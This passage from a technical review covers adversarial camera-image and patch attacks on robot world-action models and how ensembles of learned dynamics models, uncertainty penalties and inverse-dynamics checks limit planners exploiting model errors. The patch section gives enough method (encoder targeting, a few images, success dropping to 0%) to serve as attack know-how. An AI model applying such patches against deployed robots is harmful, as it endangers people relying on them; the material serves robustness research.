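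The attack altered each camera image slightly, by about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A second version also tried to keep the predicted future close to normal while changing the actions. The table shows how often the robot completed its task.

| Attack | Made against | Tested on | No attack | Random noise | Transferred attack | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes actions | Actions only | Joint | 98.1% | 71.0% | 64.1% | 61.5% |
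| Changes actions | Future first | Joint | 98.1% | 71.0% | 65.4% | 61.5% |
| Changes actions | Joint | Future first | 98.4% | 75.2% | 70.8% | 66.1% |
| Preserves the future | Future first | Joint | 98.1% | 71.0% | 65.0% | 63.0% |
| Preserves the future | Joint | Future first | 98.4% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 67.0% |

The transferred attacks were only 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points weaker than direct ones, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the variants share weaknesses. But random noise of the same size already caused most of the failures, so it is fairer to compare the damage the attacks did beyond noise. The joint model had 71.0% success under noise. The direct attack lowered that by 9.5 points, and the first transferred attack in the table lowered it by 6.9. Across the five rows, the transferred attacks had between 48% and 75% of the direct attack's additional effect.

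The transferred attacks came so close to the direct ones partly because the direct ones were weak. The direct attacks tried only 16 alterations each time the robot chose new actions. A stronger attack, with access to derivatives, reduced the robot's success rate to 49.2% for the joint model and 52.8% for the one that predicts the future first.

The version that preserves the predicted future did nearly as much harm as the other version while changing the forecast slightly less. This further complicates the comparison with planning, because a robot can fail without a correspondingly larger error in its forecast. Two models that fail under the same altered image may therefore share a fault in how they choose actions, even if their predictions of the future differ.

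### One encoder behind several models

Transfer is most complete when the models share the part under attack. Many robot models reuse a public visual encoder and train only what comes after it. In *TAPDreamer* (October 2026), Lu, Jiang and colleagues optimized a small colored patch to disturb such an encoder. The optimization used six images from a single task on each benchmark and none of the robot models' outputs. The team then placed the patch, which covered about 6.5% of the input, in the camera images of several world-action models and counted completed tasks.

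| Model | Benchmark | No patch | Random patch | Optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | LIBERO | 97.7% | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| DreamWAM, first version | LIBERO | 97.5% | 84.6% | 1.5% |
| DreamWAM, second version | LIBERO | 97.7% | 86.1% | 1.0% |
| FastWAM | RoboTwin | 90.9% | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| Motus | RoboTwin | 86.6% | 82.4% | 10.6% |

On a physical robot arm that had to put a banana in a bowl, an optimized patch reduced FastWAM's success rate from 92% to 0%, and the same patch reduced DreamWAM's from 80% to 20%. The comparison with random patches leaves little doubt that the optimization caused the failures.

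Lu and colleagues traced the effect through the encoder. With a random patch, about 1% of the change in the latent state lay outside the area of the patch, compared with 79% for the optimized patch. The change from the optimized patch was also nearly the same in every scene. Every model that uses this encoder's output therefore receives almost the same distortion, whatever its architecture. However, the patch was sensitive to position. When the researchers moved it to another corner of the image without optimizing it again, FastWAM completed 93.5% to 95.0% of its tasks.

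Patches made against vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into actions, barely transferred to FastWAM. Its success rates were 75.9% and 76.6%, about five points below its rate with a random patch. Both the attack and the models differ in this comparison, so it can't isolate the role of the encoder, but the result fits the pattern in the driving planners.

For the encoder itself, the patch is a white-box attack. FastWAM, DreamWAM and Motus look like separate models, but they are not independent where the attack takes effect. The same problem can arise in an ensemble of world models with one encoder $E$ and separately trained predictors $P_1, \dots, P_J$. In the kind of latent planning described at the start, member $j$ would give plan $a$ the cost

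$$C_j(a) = \lVert P_j(E(o), a) - E(g) \rVert^2,$$

where $o$ is the current image and $g$ the picture of the goal. Suppose the encoder assigns nearly the same latent state to a cube on its target and a cube just beside it. Even if every predictor were perfect, all $J$ members would then give a near-zero cost to a plan that leaves the cube beside the target. They would not disagree, because the encoder's mistake is part of the shared error.

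Training a separate encoder for each member would turn some of this shared error into individual error. Some shared error might remain, since the deepfake detectors with different architectures still shared weaknesses when they had the same pretraining. A planner also has to reach the confusing scene through actions the robot can perform, so it cannot add a patch to the camera image, but it may be able to push a cube to a place that the encoder confuses with the target.

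## Ensembles of dynamics models under a planner

In the experiments on robots, an attacker changed the models' observations. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, is closer to planning because an algorithm searches for the actions themselves. The world models in this field are often dynamics models, which predict a robot's next state (such as its joint angles and velocities) from its current state and action. Several groups trained ensembles of dynamics models to prevent model exploitation, and their results include the strongest evidence for ensembles.

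### Ensembles that keep collecting data

PETS, the method of Chua and colleagues described earlier, uses CEM to plan with five networks. Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state instead of a single value. The width of the distribution represents randomness in the system, while differences between the networks represent what they could not learn from limited data. After every trial, the agent adds the outcome to its recordings and retrains the networks.

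On four simulated tasks, PETS needed fewer than 100 trials to match the final performance of PPO, a standard method that learns without a world model. On half-cheetah, in which a two-legged robot learns to run, it needed 125 times less data than PPO and 8 times less than SAC, a more efficient method that also has no world model. A single network that predicted distributions came close to the full method and ranked above an ensemble of networks that predicted single values, so using several networks does not explain all of the gain.

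*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) uses an ensemble of world models to train a policy, a network that chooses an action from the current state. Like a planner, policy training searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, so it can exploit the models in the same way. The method, ME-TRPO, trains all the models on the same data and varies only the starting weights and the order of the examples. At every simulated step, a randomly chosen model predicts the next state, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit the errors of any one model.

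After every five updates, ME-TRPO also tests the policy in each of the $J$ models separately. If $\hat V_j(\pi)$ is the total reward that model $j$ predicts for policy $\pi$, the test computes the share of models that predict an improvement:

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat V_j(\pi_{\text{new}}) > \hat V_j(\pi_{\text{old}})\big].$$

Training continues while more than 70% of the models predict an improvement, so with five models at least four must do so. If the share stays too low, the policy collects more data on the real task, and all the models retrain.

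ME-TRPO matched leading model-free methods with about 100 times less data. When Kurutach and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a single model on a swimming task, the predicted reward rose at the end of each round of training while the real reward fell. Results improved with each increase in the number of models, from 1 to 5, 10 and 20. On half-cheetah, using the mean or median of five models' predictions did not prevent overfitting, and performance declined later in training. Switching between models at random was the most reliable choice across tasks, although it cannot help with an error that every model makes. It was probably more reliable because the policy then has to cope with differences between the models that an average hides.

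In both methods, the agent can also correct shared errors by acting on its plans and learning from the outcomes. If all the models wrongly predict that a violent kick makes the robot run faster, the agent tries the kick, falls over and adds the fall to the training data. Kurutach and colleagues found that using the policy's real performance to decide when to end each round worked less well than using the ensemble. The stricter test allowed too little exploration, so the model was poorly trained. The methods therefore need less data because of repeated correction as well as the ensembles, but this correction doesn't help if the first failure already does too much damage.

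### A penalty for uncertain predictions

Offline reinforcement learning removes the correction. The algorithm receives a fixed set of recordings and has to produce a policy without trying anything, so an error in the models stays there for the whole search. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

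Here $\hat r(s,a)$ is the predicted reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $u(s,a)$ is an estimate of the model's error, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The method comes with a guarantee if the estimate is never too low:

$$d\big(\hat T(s,a),\, T(s,a)\big) \le u(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

where $\hat T(s,a)$ and $T(s,a)$ are the predicted and true distributions of the next state, and $d$ is a distance between them. The weight $\lambda$ must also be large enough to cover the most reward that such an error could cost. If rewards never exceed $r_{\max}$ in size and a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is enough.

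Under these conditions, the penalized prediction for any policy is at most the reward the policy would really earn. If training finds the policy $\hat\pi$ with the best penalized prediction, its true total reward $V(\hat\pi)$ satisfies

$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \max_\pi \big[\,V(\pi) - 2\lambda\, \epsilon_u(\pi)\,\big],$$

where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the total estimated error, discounted in the same way as the rewards, along the trajectories that the model predicts for $\pi$. The factor of 2 appears because the model may underrate a good policy by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. The model should be fairly accurate for the behavior in the recordings, so $\hat\pi$ should do at least about as well as the policy that produced them.

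A shared error breaks the condition if $u$ is the disagreement among the models. When all of them predict the same wrong next state, $u$ is zero but the distance $d$ is not. The search can then exploit the error without penalty. As with reward models and judges, one cannot tell from the members' outputs alone whether this has happened.

In their experiments, Yu and colleagues set $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, rather than to the networks' disagreement. Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution, so this could sometimes expose a shared error, because networks that agree on the most likely next state may still predict a wide distribution around it. But Chua and colleagues warn that the predicted variance can take arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs, which is where the penalty matters most. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate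 has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave the choice of $\lambda$ to the user. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) likewise describes such estimates as heuristics used in place of a true upper bound on the error.

The penalty still helped when the task differed from the recordings. In one test, the recordings showed a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The best recorded run would have scored 2,312 on this task. A policy trained inside the models without a penalty scored 14, while MOPO's policy scored 2,531. In a second test, the recordings showed a half-cheetah running, and the new task rewarded jumping. The penalty raised the score from 2,971 to 4,017.

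### Stopping where the models disagree

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use disagreement directly and block uncertain actions instead of penalizing them gradually. They train four networks $f_1, \dots, f_4$ on the same recordings, with different starting weights and a different order of examples, and measure the largest difference between any two predictions:

$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\; \lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\rVert_2.$$

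If the networks' predictions disagree by more than a threshold, the simulated trajectory moves to a halt state, where it stays and receives a large negative reward. A policy trained in this pessimistic model learns to avoid the states and actions on which the networks disagree.

The guarantee again depends on the true error. Suppose the algorithm treats an action as known only if it can guarantee that the predicted distribution of the next state is within a distance $\alpha$ of the true one. If the model also has the right starting states and all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the pessimistic prediction $\hat V_p(\pi)$ satisfies

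$$\hat V_p(\pi) \;\le\; V(\pi) + \frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha.$$

With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, total rewards range from −100 to 100. The model can then overrate a policy by up to 19.8 if $\alpha$ is 0.001, and by up to 198, nearly the whole range, if $\alpha$ is 0.01, because small errors can accumulate over a long trajectory. A low $\mathrm{disc}$ does not guarantee any particular $\alpha$, because four networks with the same large error have a $\mathrm{disc}$ of zero, and the algorithm would treat the action as known.

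Kidambi and colleagues compared predicted and real rewards throughout training on simulated robots. The pessimistic prediction never substantially exceeded the real reward. When they trained policies in a learned model without a safeguard, performance on three of the four robots could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. These results are good evidence that the disagreement test caught most of the errors that mattered on these tasks. However, they measure shared error only indirectly, because the halt penalty lowers the predicted total and could offset some overrating elsewhere in a trajectory.

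Both methods have results on the same benchmark, which covers three simulated robots and four kinds of recordings. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. The table averages the scores over the three robots. The first column of scores is for MBPO, which MOPO builds on. MBPO also uses learned models but has no penalty.

| Recordings | No penalty (MBPO) | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|
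| Random actions | 14.6 | 20.2 | 38.8 |
| A partly trained agent | 15.3 | 29.4 | 71.8 |
| Everything an agent did while it learned | 39.8 | 53.2 | 61.2 |
| Half from an expert, half from a weaker agent | 24.4 | 43.9 | 85.9 |
| Average | 23.5 | 36.7 | 64.4 |

MOReL trains its policies with a different algorithm, so its lead over MOPO does not show that blocking is better than penalizing. The comparison between MOPO and MBPO is cleaner, and MOPO scored higher in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was a one-legged hopping robot with half of its recordings from an expert. There, the score was 23.7 with the penalty and 56.0 without it, while a policy that imitated the recordings scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the recordings contain it. Because the penalty depends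 on an imperfect estimate of the error, it can also steer a policy away from good actions.

### Planning compared with the true simulator

PETS plans with CEM, but MOPO and MOReL train policies. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) studied ensembles under a CEM-based planner on five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, catching a ball in a cup, walking on two legs, and making a humanoid stand. For each task, they recorded 500 episodes from five stages of another agent's training and trained the models only on those recordings. They then ran the same planner with the learned models and with the true simulator, which served as a perfect model.

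The five members of each ensemble were trained on the same data, but with different initial weights and with the examples batched and ordered differently. The planner simulated each trajectory with a single member throughout and averaged the rewards over the trajectories.

On every task except the humanoid, planning with an ensemble achieved only slightly less reward than planning with the simulator. Lutter and colleagues varied the size of the ensemble on these four tasks. For deterministic networks, which predict a single next state, using an ensemble instead of a single network doubled the reward on the ball-in-cup task and raised it by up to 20% on the other three. Networks that predict distributions gained more on all of these tasks except the pole. Increasing the ensemble beyond five members added little.

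The deterministic ensembles also performed well on a new task and with less frequent replanning. Using recordings from the walking task, they earned an average reward of 504 on a running task, compared with 590 for the true simulator. On the ball-in-cup and walking tasks, their reward did not fall when the planner replanned less often, even though each plan had to remain valid for longer.

The planner still exploited the models. On the ball-in-cup task, it sometimes tried to move the ball through the solid bottom of the cup. The models had predicted collisions between the ball and the cup for ordinary action sequences. The error appeared only when the planner searched for a good sequence and found one where the models predicted that the ball would pass through the cup. The planner found such sequences by considering only 200 candidates in each round of planning, though it ran many rounds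 during an episode.

For the humanoid, the planner found actions that made the predicted body float in midair. The predicted reward was too high at almost every step. This case is less surprising, because the models' predictions for the humanoid were obviously wrong even without a search. Lutter and colleagues concluded that ensembles are "not sufficient to prevent model exploitation". They suggested including the planner when training the models, so that training reduces the gap between predicted and real reward.

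The ball-in-cup task also shows why ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem. The planner solved the task with deterministic models that predicted in steps of about 1/25 of a second. It failed with models that used steps of 1/50 of a second, even though their error on test recordings was roughly a tenth as large. Lutter and colleagues explain that a model for this task does not need to predict exactly where the ball goes after a collision, as long as it never lets the ball pass through the cup.

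Lutter and colleagues did not report whether all five members predicted that the ball would pass through the cup, so the study does not establish whether the models shared the errors that the planner exploited. The planner used the average reward with no penalty for disagreement, so it could choose a plan even if some members predicted failure. The worst-case rule or a disagreement penalty might have rejected the plan if only one or two members made the mistake, but neither would have helped if all five did.

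The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so one wrong member out of five can raise the average by at most 0.2 per step. An error in a single member therefore cannot beat a plan that all the members correctly predict will do much better. But it could still decide the outcome if the planner has not yet found a good way to catch the ball. A 2026 comparison of five predictors, described below, bears on the same question.

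### How well disagreement tracks error

Lutter and colleagues observed that disagreement rose in plausible places, such as when the finger touched the object or the walker's feet touched the floor. Movement is hard to predict at contact because it changes abruptly. The finger and ball-in-cup tasks, where two moving bodies collide, were among those most prone to exploitation. So disagreement contains information about where dynamics models are likely to be wrong.

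Disagreement can correlate well with true error and still fail to protect a planner. Even if a disagreement test leaves only one candidate in 10,000 both badly overrated and undetected, a search of the size described earlier is more likely than not to include one. The planner will choose that candidate if its predicted reward is higher than that of the best accurately rated plan. To measure how useful disagreement is for planning, researchers would therefore have to compare it with true error on the plans a search selects, not only on recorded data.

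Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, provide indirect evidence that an ensemble can leave some exploitable errors. They trained a PETS ensemble on half-cheetah for 300 episodes and then added a second check to the planner. The check was a separate network that assigns a number, called an energy, to each predicted transition from one state to the next. The energy is low if the transition resembles the training data and high if it does not. With $\hat s_t$ as the predicted state at step $t$ and $E$ as the energy, the planner maximizes

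$$\sum_t \Big[\, r(\hat s_t, a_t) - \alpha\, E(\hat s_t, a_t, \hat s_{t+1}) \Big],$$

where $\alpha$ now sets the weight of the check. The average total reward rose from 10,955 to 13,052. The standard deviation was about 2,800 in both cases, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, and Boney and colleagues saw no improvement on three other tasks.

This test of familiarity could catch some shared errors that disagreement misses. If five models all predict that a robot can run at an impossible speed, they may not disagree, but the transition would still look unlike anything in the recordings. The test would probably miss a shared error about a familiar situation, such as one caused by a misleading pattern in the recordings. It also discourages plans that are new but good, such as running at an angle when every recording shows a robot running straight.

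Disagreement can also guide the collection of new data. Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Ensemble Exploration and Exploitation*, give an agent a bonus for real actions on which its models disagree, because those actions should teach the models the most. During training on simulated steps, they instead reduce the weight of a step as the variance $D$ of the models' predictions increases:

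$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\tau D}} + 0.5,$$

where the positive number $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls. A step on which all the models agree has a weight of 1, and even extreme disagreement reduces the weight only to 0.5. A shared error therefore counts fully in training and earns no exploration bonus, so the agent has no special reason to test it. The agent may still discover the error if the false prediction looks rewarding enough to act on.

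### Uncertainty penalties in recent work

Uncertainty penalties are now common in offline reinforcement learning. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same formula as MOPO and describes ensemble disagreement as the typical estimate of what a model has not learned from limited data. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the method to real robots. It trains policies inside a world model learned from recordings and penalizes transitions where the model's predictions are uncertain. Its main result is that this kind of offline learning can work on physical machines.

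Recent results for planners with latent states are more mixed. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, built a planner on a system called TD-MPC2, which has one latent dynamics model and an ensemble of value functions. A value function estimates the total future reward from a given state and action. These estimates tell the planner what is likely to happen after the last step it simulates. Spieler and Behnke penalize plans on which the value functions disagree. If $\hat q_1, \dots, \hat q_M$ are the estimates for one step of a plan, the penalty for that step is proportional to

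$$u = \mathrm{mean}(\hat q_1, \dots, \hat q_M)\cdot \mathrm{std}(\hat q_1, \dots, \hat q_M).$$

Multiplying by the mean adjusts the penalty to the scale of the rewards, so the same weight can work for different tasks. They tested the penalty on four tasks, using models from BMPC, an extension of TD-MPC2 with a better policy. The table shows means and standard deviations over three training runs.

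| Task | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a two-link pendulum | 596 ± 50 | 583 ± 58 |
| Running with a humanoid | 531 ± 38 | 524 ± 39 |
| Pressing a button (success rate) | 0.67 ± 0.47 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Reaching with a humanoid | 4,348 ± 215 | 4,239 ± 232 |

All the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. One reason may be that Dream-MPC searches very little. At each step, it takes five action sequences from a trained policy and improves each with one gradient step on the predicted reward, which requires 15 evaluations of the world model. TD-MPC2's own planner uses 9,216 evaluations, so it has far more opportunity to exploit errors. But when Spieler and Behnke added the penalty to that planner, average scores fell in all three groups of tasks they tested. With BMPC's planner, which searches in the same way, scores improved slightly in two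 groups and not in the third. The penalty helped more when they also used Dream-MPC during training.

We can learn little from these results about disagreement between dynamics models, because TD-MPC2 has only one. All of its value functions evaluate the same predicted state. If the dynamics model wrongly predicts that a ball has landed in the cup, the value functions may all correctly assign that state a high value, and the penalty will be close to zero.

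## Longer searches in latent world models

Tian and colleagues executed the planner's current plan in a simulator after every iteration of CEM, each time from the same starting state, to see whether the planner found a good plan and then dropped it. Tests that measure only the outcome of a finished search or a whole episode can't show this. Their main example is DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features computed by a frozen, pretrained image encoder. In the task, Wall, an agent has to go through a door to reach a goal in another room.

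### Success after each iteration

On 148 Wall problems, the success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 search iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30, the number the released planner uses. When Tian and colleagues extended the search to 60 iterations, the success rate fell to 0.28. The predicted cost fell throughout the first 30 iterations, but the true cost, which is the same distance to the goal computed from the simulator's image, began to rise after iteration 11.

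LeWM showed a weaker form of the same pattern on two tasks. Success fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on a task where a robot arm had to move a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another task with a door between two rooms. On all three tasks, the search reduced the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200.

To see why, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single iteration on Wall and compared their predicted and true costs. On average, 85% of the predicted difference between two candidates also appeared in their true costs at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20. The candidates are probably more alike by then, so their real differences are small and the model's errors affect the ranking more. CEM then samples around the top-ranked ones, and this feedback makes the bounds on overrating for reward models unreliable here.

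### The adversarial rate

A planner's success rate does not separate problems it never solved from problems it solved and lost. Tian and colleagues therefore define the adversarial rate as

$$\frac{\text{problems that the plan of some iteration solves and the final plan fails}}{\text{problems that the plan of some iteration solves}}.$$

On Wall, CEM solved 122 of the 148 problems at some iteration, but its final plan failed on 64 of those, an adversarial rate of 52%. They calculated this rate for 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Besides CEM, they tested MPPI, a related planner that averages its samples, giving more weight to those with a lower predicted cost. JEPA-WM is a third released world model. The table gives each adversarial rate, followed by the number of problems lost out of those solved at some iteration.

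| Task | World model | Rate with CEM | Rate with MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 52% (64 of 122) | 68% (75 of 111) |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 14% (15 of 104) | 32% (35 of 110) |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | LeWM | 47% (64 of 137) | not tested |
| Cube | LeWM | 16% (25 of 152) | 17% (25 of 151) |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | 7% (12 of 165) | 7% (13 of 185) |
| PushT (pushing a block) | LeWM | 8% (15 of 178) | not tested |
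| PushT | JEPA-WM | 6% (3 of 48) | not tested |
| PushT | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 46) | not tested |
| PointMaze (ball in a maze) | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 50) | not tested |

Adversarial plans are therefore common in some settings and almost absent in others. With the same planner and the same kind of world model, the rate was 52% on Wall and zero on PushT and PointMaze. The rate excludes problems that no iteration solved. Wall had 26 of these, and their final plans may have been adversarial too. But some of the rates below 10% could be due to plans that ended close to the limit for success and crossed it by chance.

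The world model's own predictions did not reveal which plans were bad. Tian and colleagues could compare a successful earlier plan with the failing final one on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems, and the failing plan always had the lower predicted cost. They also tested how well various scores distinguished plans that had turned adversarial from plans that still worked, using AUROC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The predicted cost had an AUROC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. A familiarity score, the distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training example, had 0.47 and 0.46. It failed because the predicted final states of nearly all adversarial plans looked as ordinary as real images.

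Limiting every action to the range found in the training data reduced the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%, but left the rate on Cube at 16%. Only 3% of the actions on Cube were outside that range before the limit was applied. The planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts, much as the planner of Lutter and colleagues found sequences that moved a ball through a cup.

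### A fault in the stored positions

Tian and colleagues looked for the cause in Wall, which had the highest rates, and found it in the training data. Each recording contains images and a stored position for the agent. In the images, the agent moves two units per unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. DINO-WM learned both relationships, so it underestimates by half how much an action changes the agent's position.

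Suppose the goal is 10 units away. Five units of action would be enough to reach it, but the model predicts that 10 are needed. A plan with 10 units of action would therefore reach the goal in the model's forecast, while the real agent would travel 20 units or hit a wall. The adversarial plans on this task did use actions that were too large. The validation loss, which measures error on held-out recordings, did not reveal the problem, presumably because the positions stored in those recordings have the same fault.

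Tian and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on positions corrected with the simulator. The success rate of CEM's final plan rose from 0.39 to 0.82, and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. Positions read from the images worked similarly well, with a success rate of 0.85. On a subset of 50 problems, the same fine-tuning reached 0.84 with corrected positions and 0.42 with the original ones, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement.

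This accounts for nearly all the adversarial plans that CEM found with DINO-WM on Wall. It does not explain the rates of 47% on Reacher and 16% on Cube, for which Tian and colleagues identify no comparable fault.

### Five predictors and a penalty for disagreement

The fault on Wall allows an unusually direct test of an ensemble because the source of the error is known. Tian and colleagues trained four more predictors, combined them with the released one, and added a penalty for disagreement among the five to each plan's cost. The table compares this with other ways of improving CEM's final plan on the same 148 problems.

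| Method on Wall | Success |
|---|---|
| CEM with the released model | 0.39 |
| Three times as many candidates per iteration | 0.45 |
| Actions limited to the range of the training data | 0.52 |
| Search stopped at the best iteration | 0.56 |
| Penalty for disagreement among five predictors | 0.61 |
| Check of each planned action against the predicted states | 0.64 |
| Check of the sum of every five actions | 0.76 |
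| Model fine-tuned on corrected positions | 0.82–0.85 |

The ensemble closed about half of the gap between the released model and the one fine-tuned with the simulator's positions, so the predictors must have disagreed about many of the bad plans. One likely reason is that those plans contained actions larger than any in the recordings, so the separately trained predictors had no data to make them agree. Limiting actions to the range in the recordings achieved part of the same improvement without an ensemble.

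The plans that still failed are harder to interpret. Predictors trained on the same faulty positions should all learn that a unit of action moves the agent one unit. In the notation used earlier, if a plan's actions add up to 6, the true movement is 12 and predictor $j$ forecasts

$$6 + u_j = 12 + \underbrace{(-6)}_{c} + u_j.$$

The shared error of −6 does not affect the disagreement. This would explain why the penalty achieved much less than corrected labels did. But this is an inference, because Tian and colleagues do not report each predictor's forecasts for the failed plans. A poorly chosen penalty weight, or a penalty that also rejected some good plans, could also have contributed.

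The experiment also used only one task and one kind of ensemble. DINO-WM's encoder is frozen, so retraining the predictor leaves any error in the encoder unchanged. Predictors trained on recordings with correct positions, or on a mixture of both kinds, would probably have disagreed much more.

### Reading the actions back

The most successful method that left the world model unchanged uses an inverse-dynamics network, which estimates the action that led from one state to the next. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) uses this network to address a weakness of the usual planning cost, which measures only how close the predicted final state is to the goal. The method infers an action from each pair of successive predicted states and penalizes the plan if the inferred actions differ from the planned ones.

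Tian and colleagues found that this comparison requires information that the states don't contain when a world model predicts only one state for every five actions. Suppose an agent on a line makes five moves of 1 in one plan, and one move of 5 followed by four pauses in another. Both plans lead to the same next state, so a network can recover only the sum of the moves from the states, not the individual moves. On TwoRoom, a network trained to estimate the sum explained 96% of its variance, while one trained to estimate the individual actions did no better than always guessing their average.

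Their check therefore compares sums. Let $s(a_t)$ be the sum of the actions in block $t$ of a plan with $B$ blocks, $\hat z_t$ the predicted state at the start of that block, and $g$ the inverse-dynamics network. The mismatch is

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{B} \big\lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\big\rVert^2,$$

and the planner minimizes

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\, r(a),$$

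where $\hat c(a)$ is the ordinary predicted cost. The two standard deviations, $\sigma(\hat c)$ and $\sigma(r)$, are taken over the candidates of the current iteration and put both terms on the same scale. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the check. The network took 4.5 minutes to train on Wall and 15 on Cube, and it increased planning time by 0.2% and 3.1%.

The mismatch does not have to identify every adversarial plan. If $\lambda$ is the full weight on $r$ in the formula above, the planner prefers a genuine plan to an adversarial one whenever

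$$\lambda\,\big[r(a^{\text{adv}}) - r(a^{\text{gen}})\big] > \hat c(a^{\text{gen}}) - \hat c(a^{\text{adv}}).$$

The extra mismatch of the adversarial plan only has to outweigh the model's mistaken preference for it.

An ensemble compares predictions with one another, so it cannot detect an error they all share. The check instead compares a prediction with the planned actions, which the planner knows exactly. If five predictors forecast the same impossible movement, that movement may still not match the actions that were supposed to cause it. On Wall, the inverse-dynamics network learned from encoded images in which the agent moves the correct distance, so the faulty positions probably did not distort what it learned, although Tian and colleagues do not test this explanation separately.

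The check can itself miss errors, because its network learns from the same recordings as the world model. In the earlier gripper example, every recorded lift follows a firm grip. A world model may wrongly predict a lift when the gripper closes on nothing, and an inverse-dynamics network shown that predicted lift would probably infer a firm grip. The planned and inferred actions would match, so the plan would pass the check.

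The check helped most where the adversarial rate was high. On Wall, it lowered the rate for CEM from 52% to 10%. MPPI's success rose from 0.56 to 0.94 with JEPA-WM on Wall and from 0.24 to 0.55 with DINO-WM. CEM's success on Cube rose from 0.64 to 0.79 without replanning and from 0.70 to 0.81 with it. Reacher improved only from 0.37 to 0.41, perhaps because the effects of forces on an arm's joints do not simply add up. Where the planner rarely lost a solved problem, the check did not help significantly and sometimes seemed to do harm. With JEPA-WM on PushT, for example, success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. A very long search also weakened the check. On Wall, success with the check was 0.76 after 30 iterations but 0.65 after 60.

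### How much error fine-tuned copies share

The experiment on Wall measured how an ensemble performed but not how similar its members' errors were. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, measured that similarity for DINO-WM and LeWM on five tasks. They saved 128 candidate plans from the last round of a CEM search and executed all of them in the simulator. This let them compare each model's predicted costs with the true costs on plans a search had selected, rather than on ordinary recordings.

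The ensemble members were checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. Lu and colleagues started from a released model and continued its training three times with different random seeds. They did this for each of three training recipes, which differed in data or loss. Within each recipe, they rescaled each checkpoint's predicted costs to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, averaged the rescaled costs across the three checkpoints, and added a penalty for disagreement.

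As with the judges, only errors that change the order of the candidates matter. Suppose the predicted costs $\hat c_k$ match the true costs $c_k$ after some rescaling by $a > 0$ and shift by $b$, except for leftover errors $u_k = a\hat c_k + b - c_k$. If the planner picks candidate $j$ and the best one is $k^*$, then $\hat c_j \le \hat c_{k^*}$, and therefore

$$c_j - c_{k^*} \;\le\; u_{k^*} - u_j \;\le\; 2\max_k |u_k|.$$

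To measure how much of the leftover error was individual, Lu and colleagues correlated the errors of two checkpoints on the 13 candidates with the lowest true costs and subtracted the correlation from 1. The table gives this individual share. It also shows how much averaging three checkpoints, without a disagreement penalty, improved the choice of plan over using a single checkpoint. The improvement is a percentage of the gap between the released model's choice and the choice based on true costs.

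| Model and task | Individual share, same recipe | Individual share, different recipes | Gain, same recipe | Gain, different recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, PushT | 0.20 | 0.29 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | 0.10 | 0.16 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| LeWM, Reacher | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| LeWM, Cube | 0.07 | 0.13 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| DINO-WM, PushT | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | 0.09 | 0.32 | 7.5 | 14.7 |

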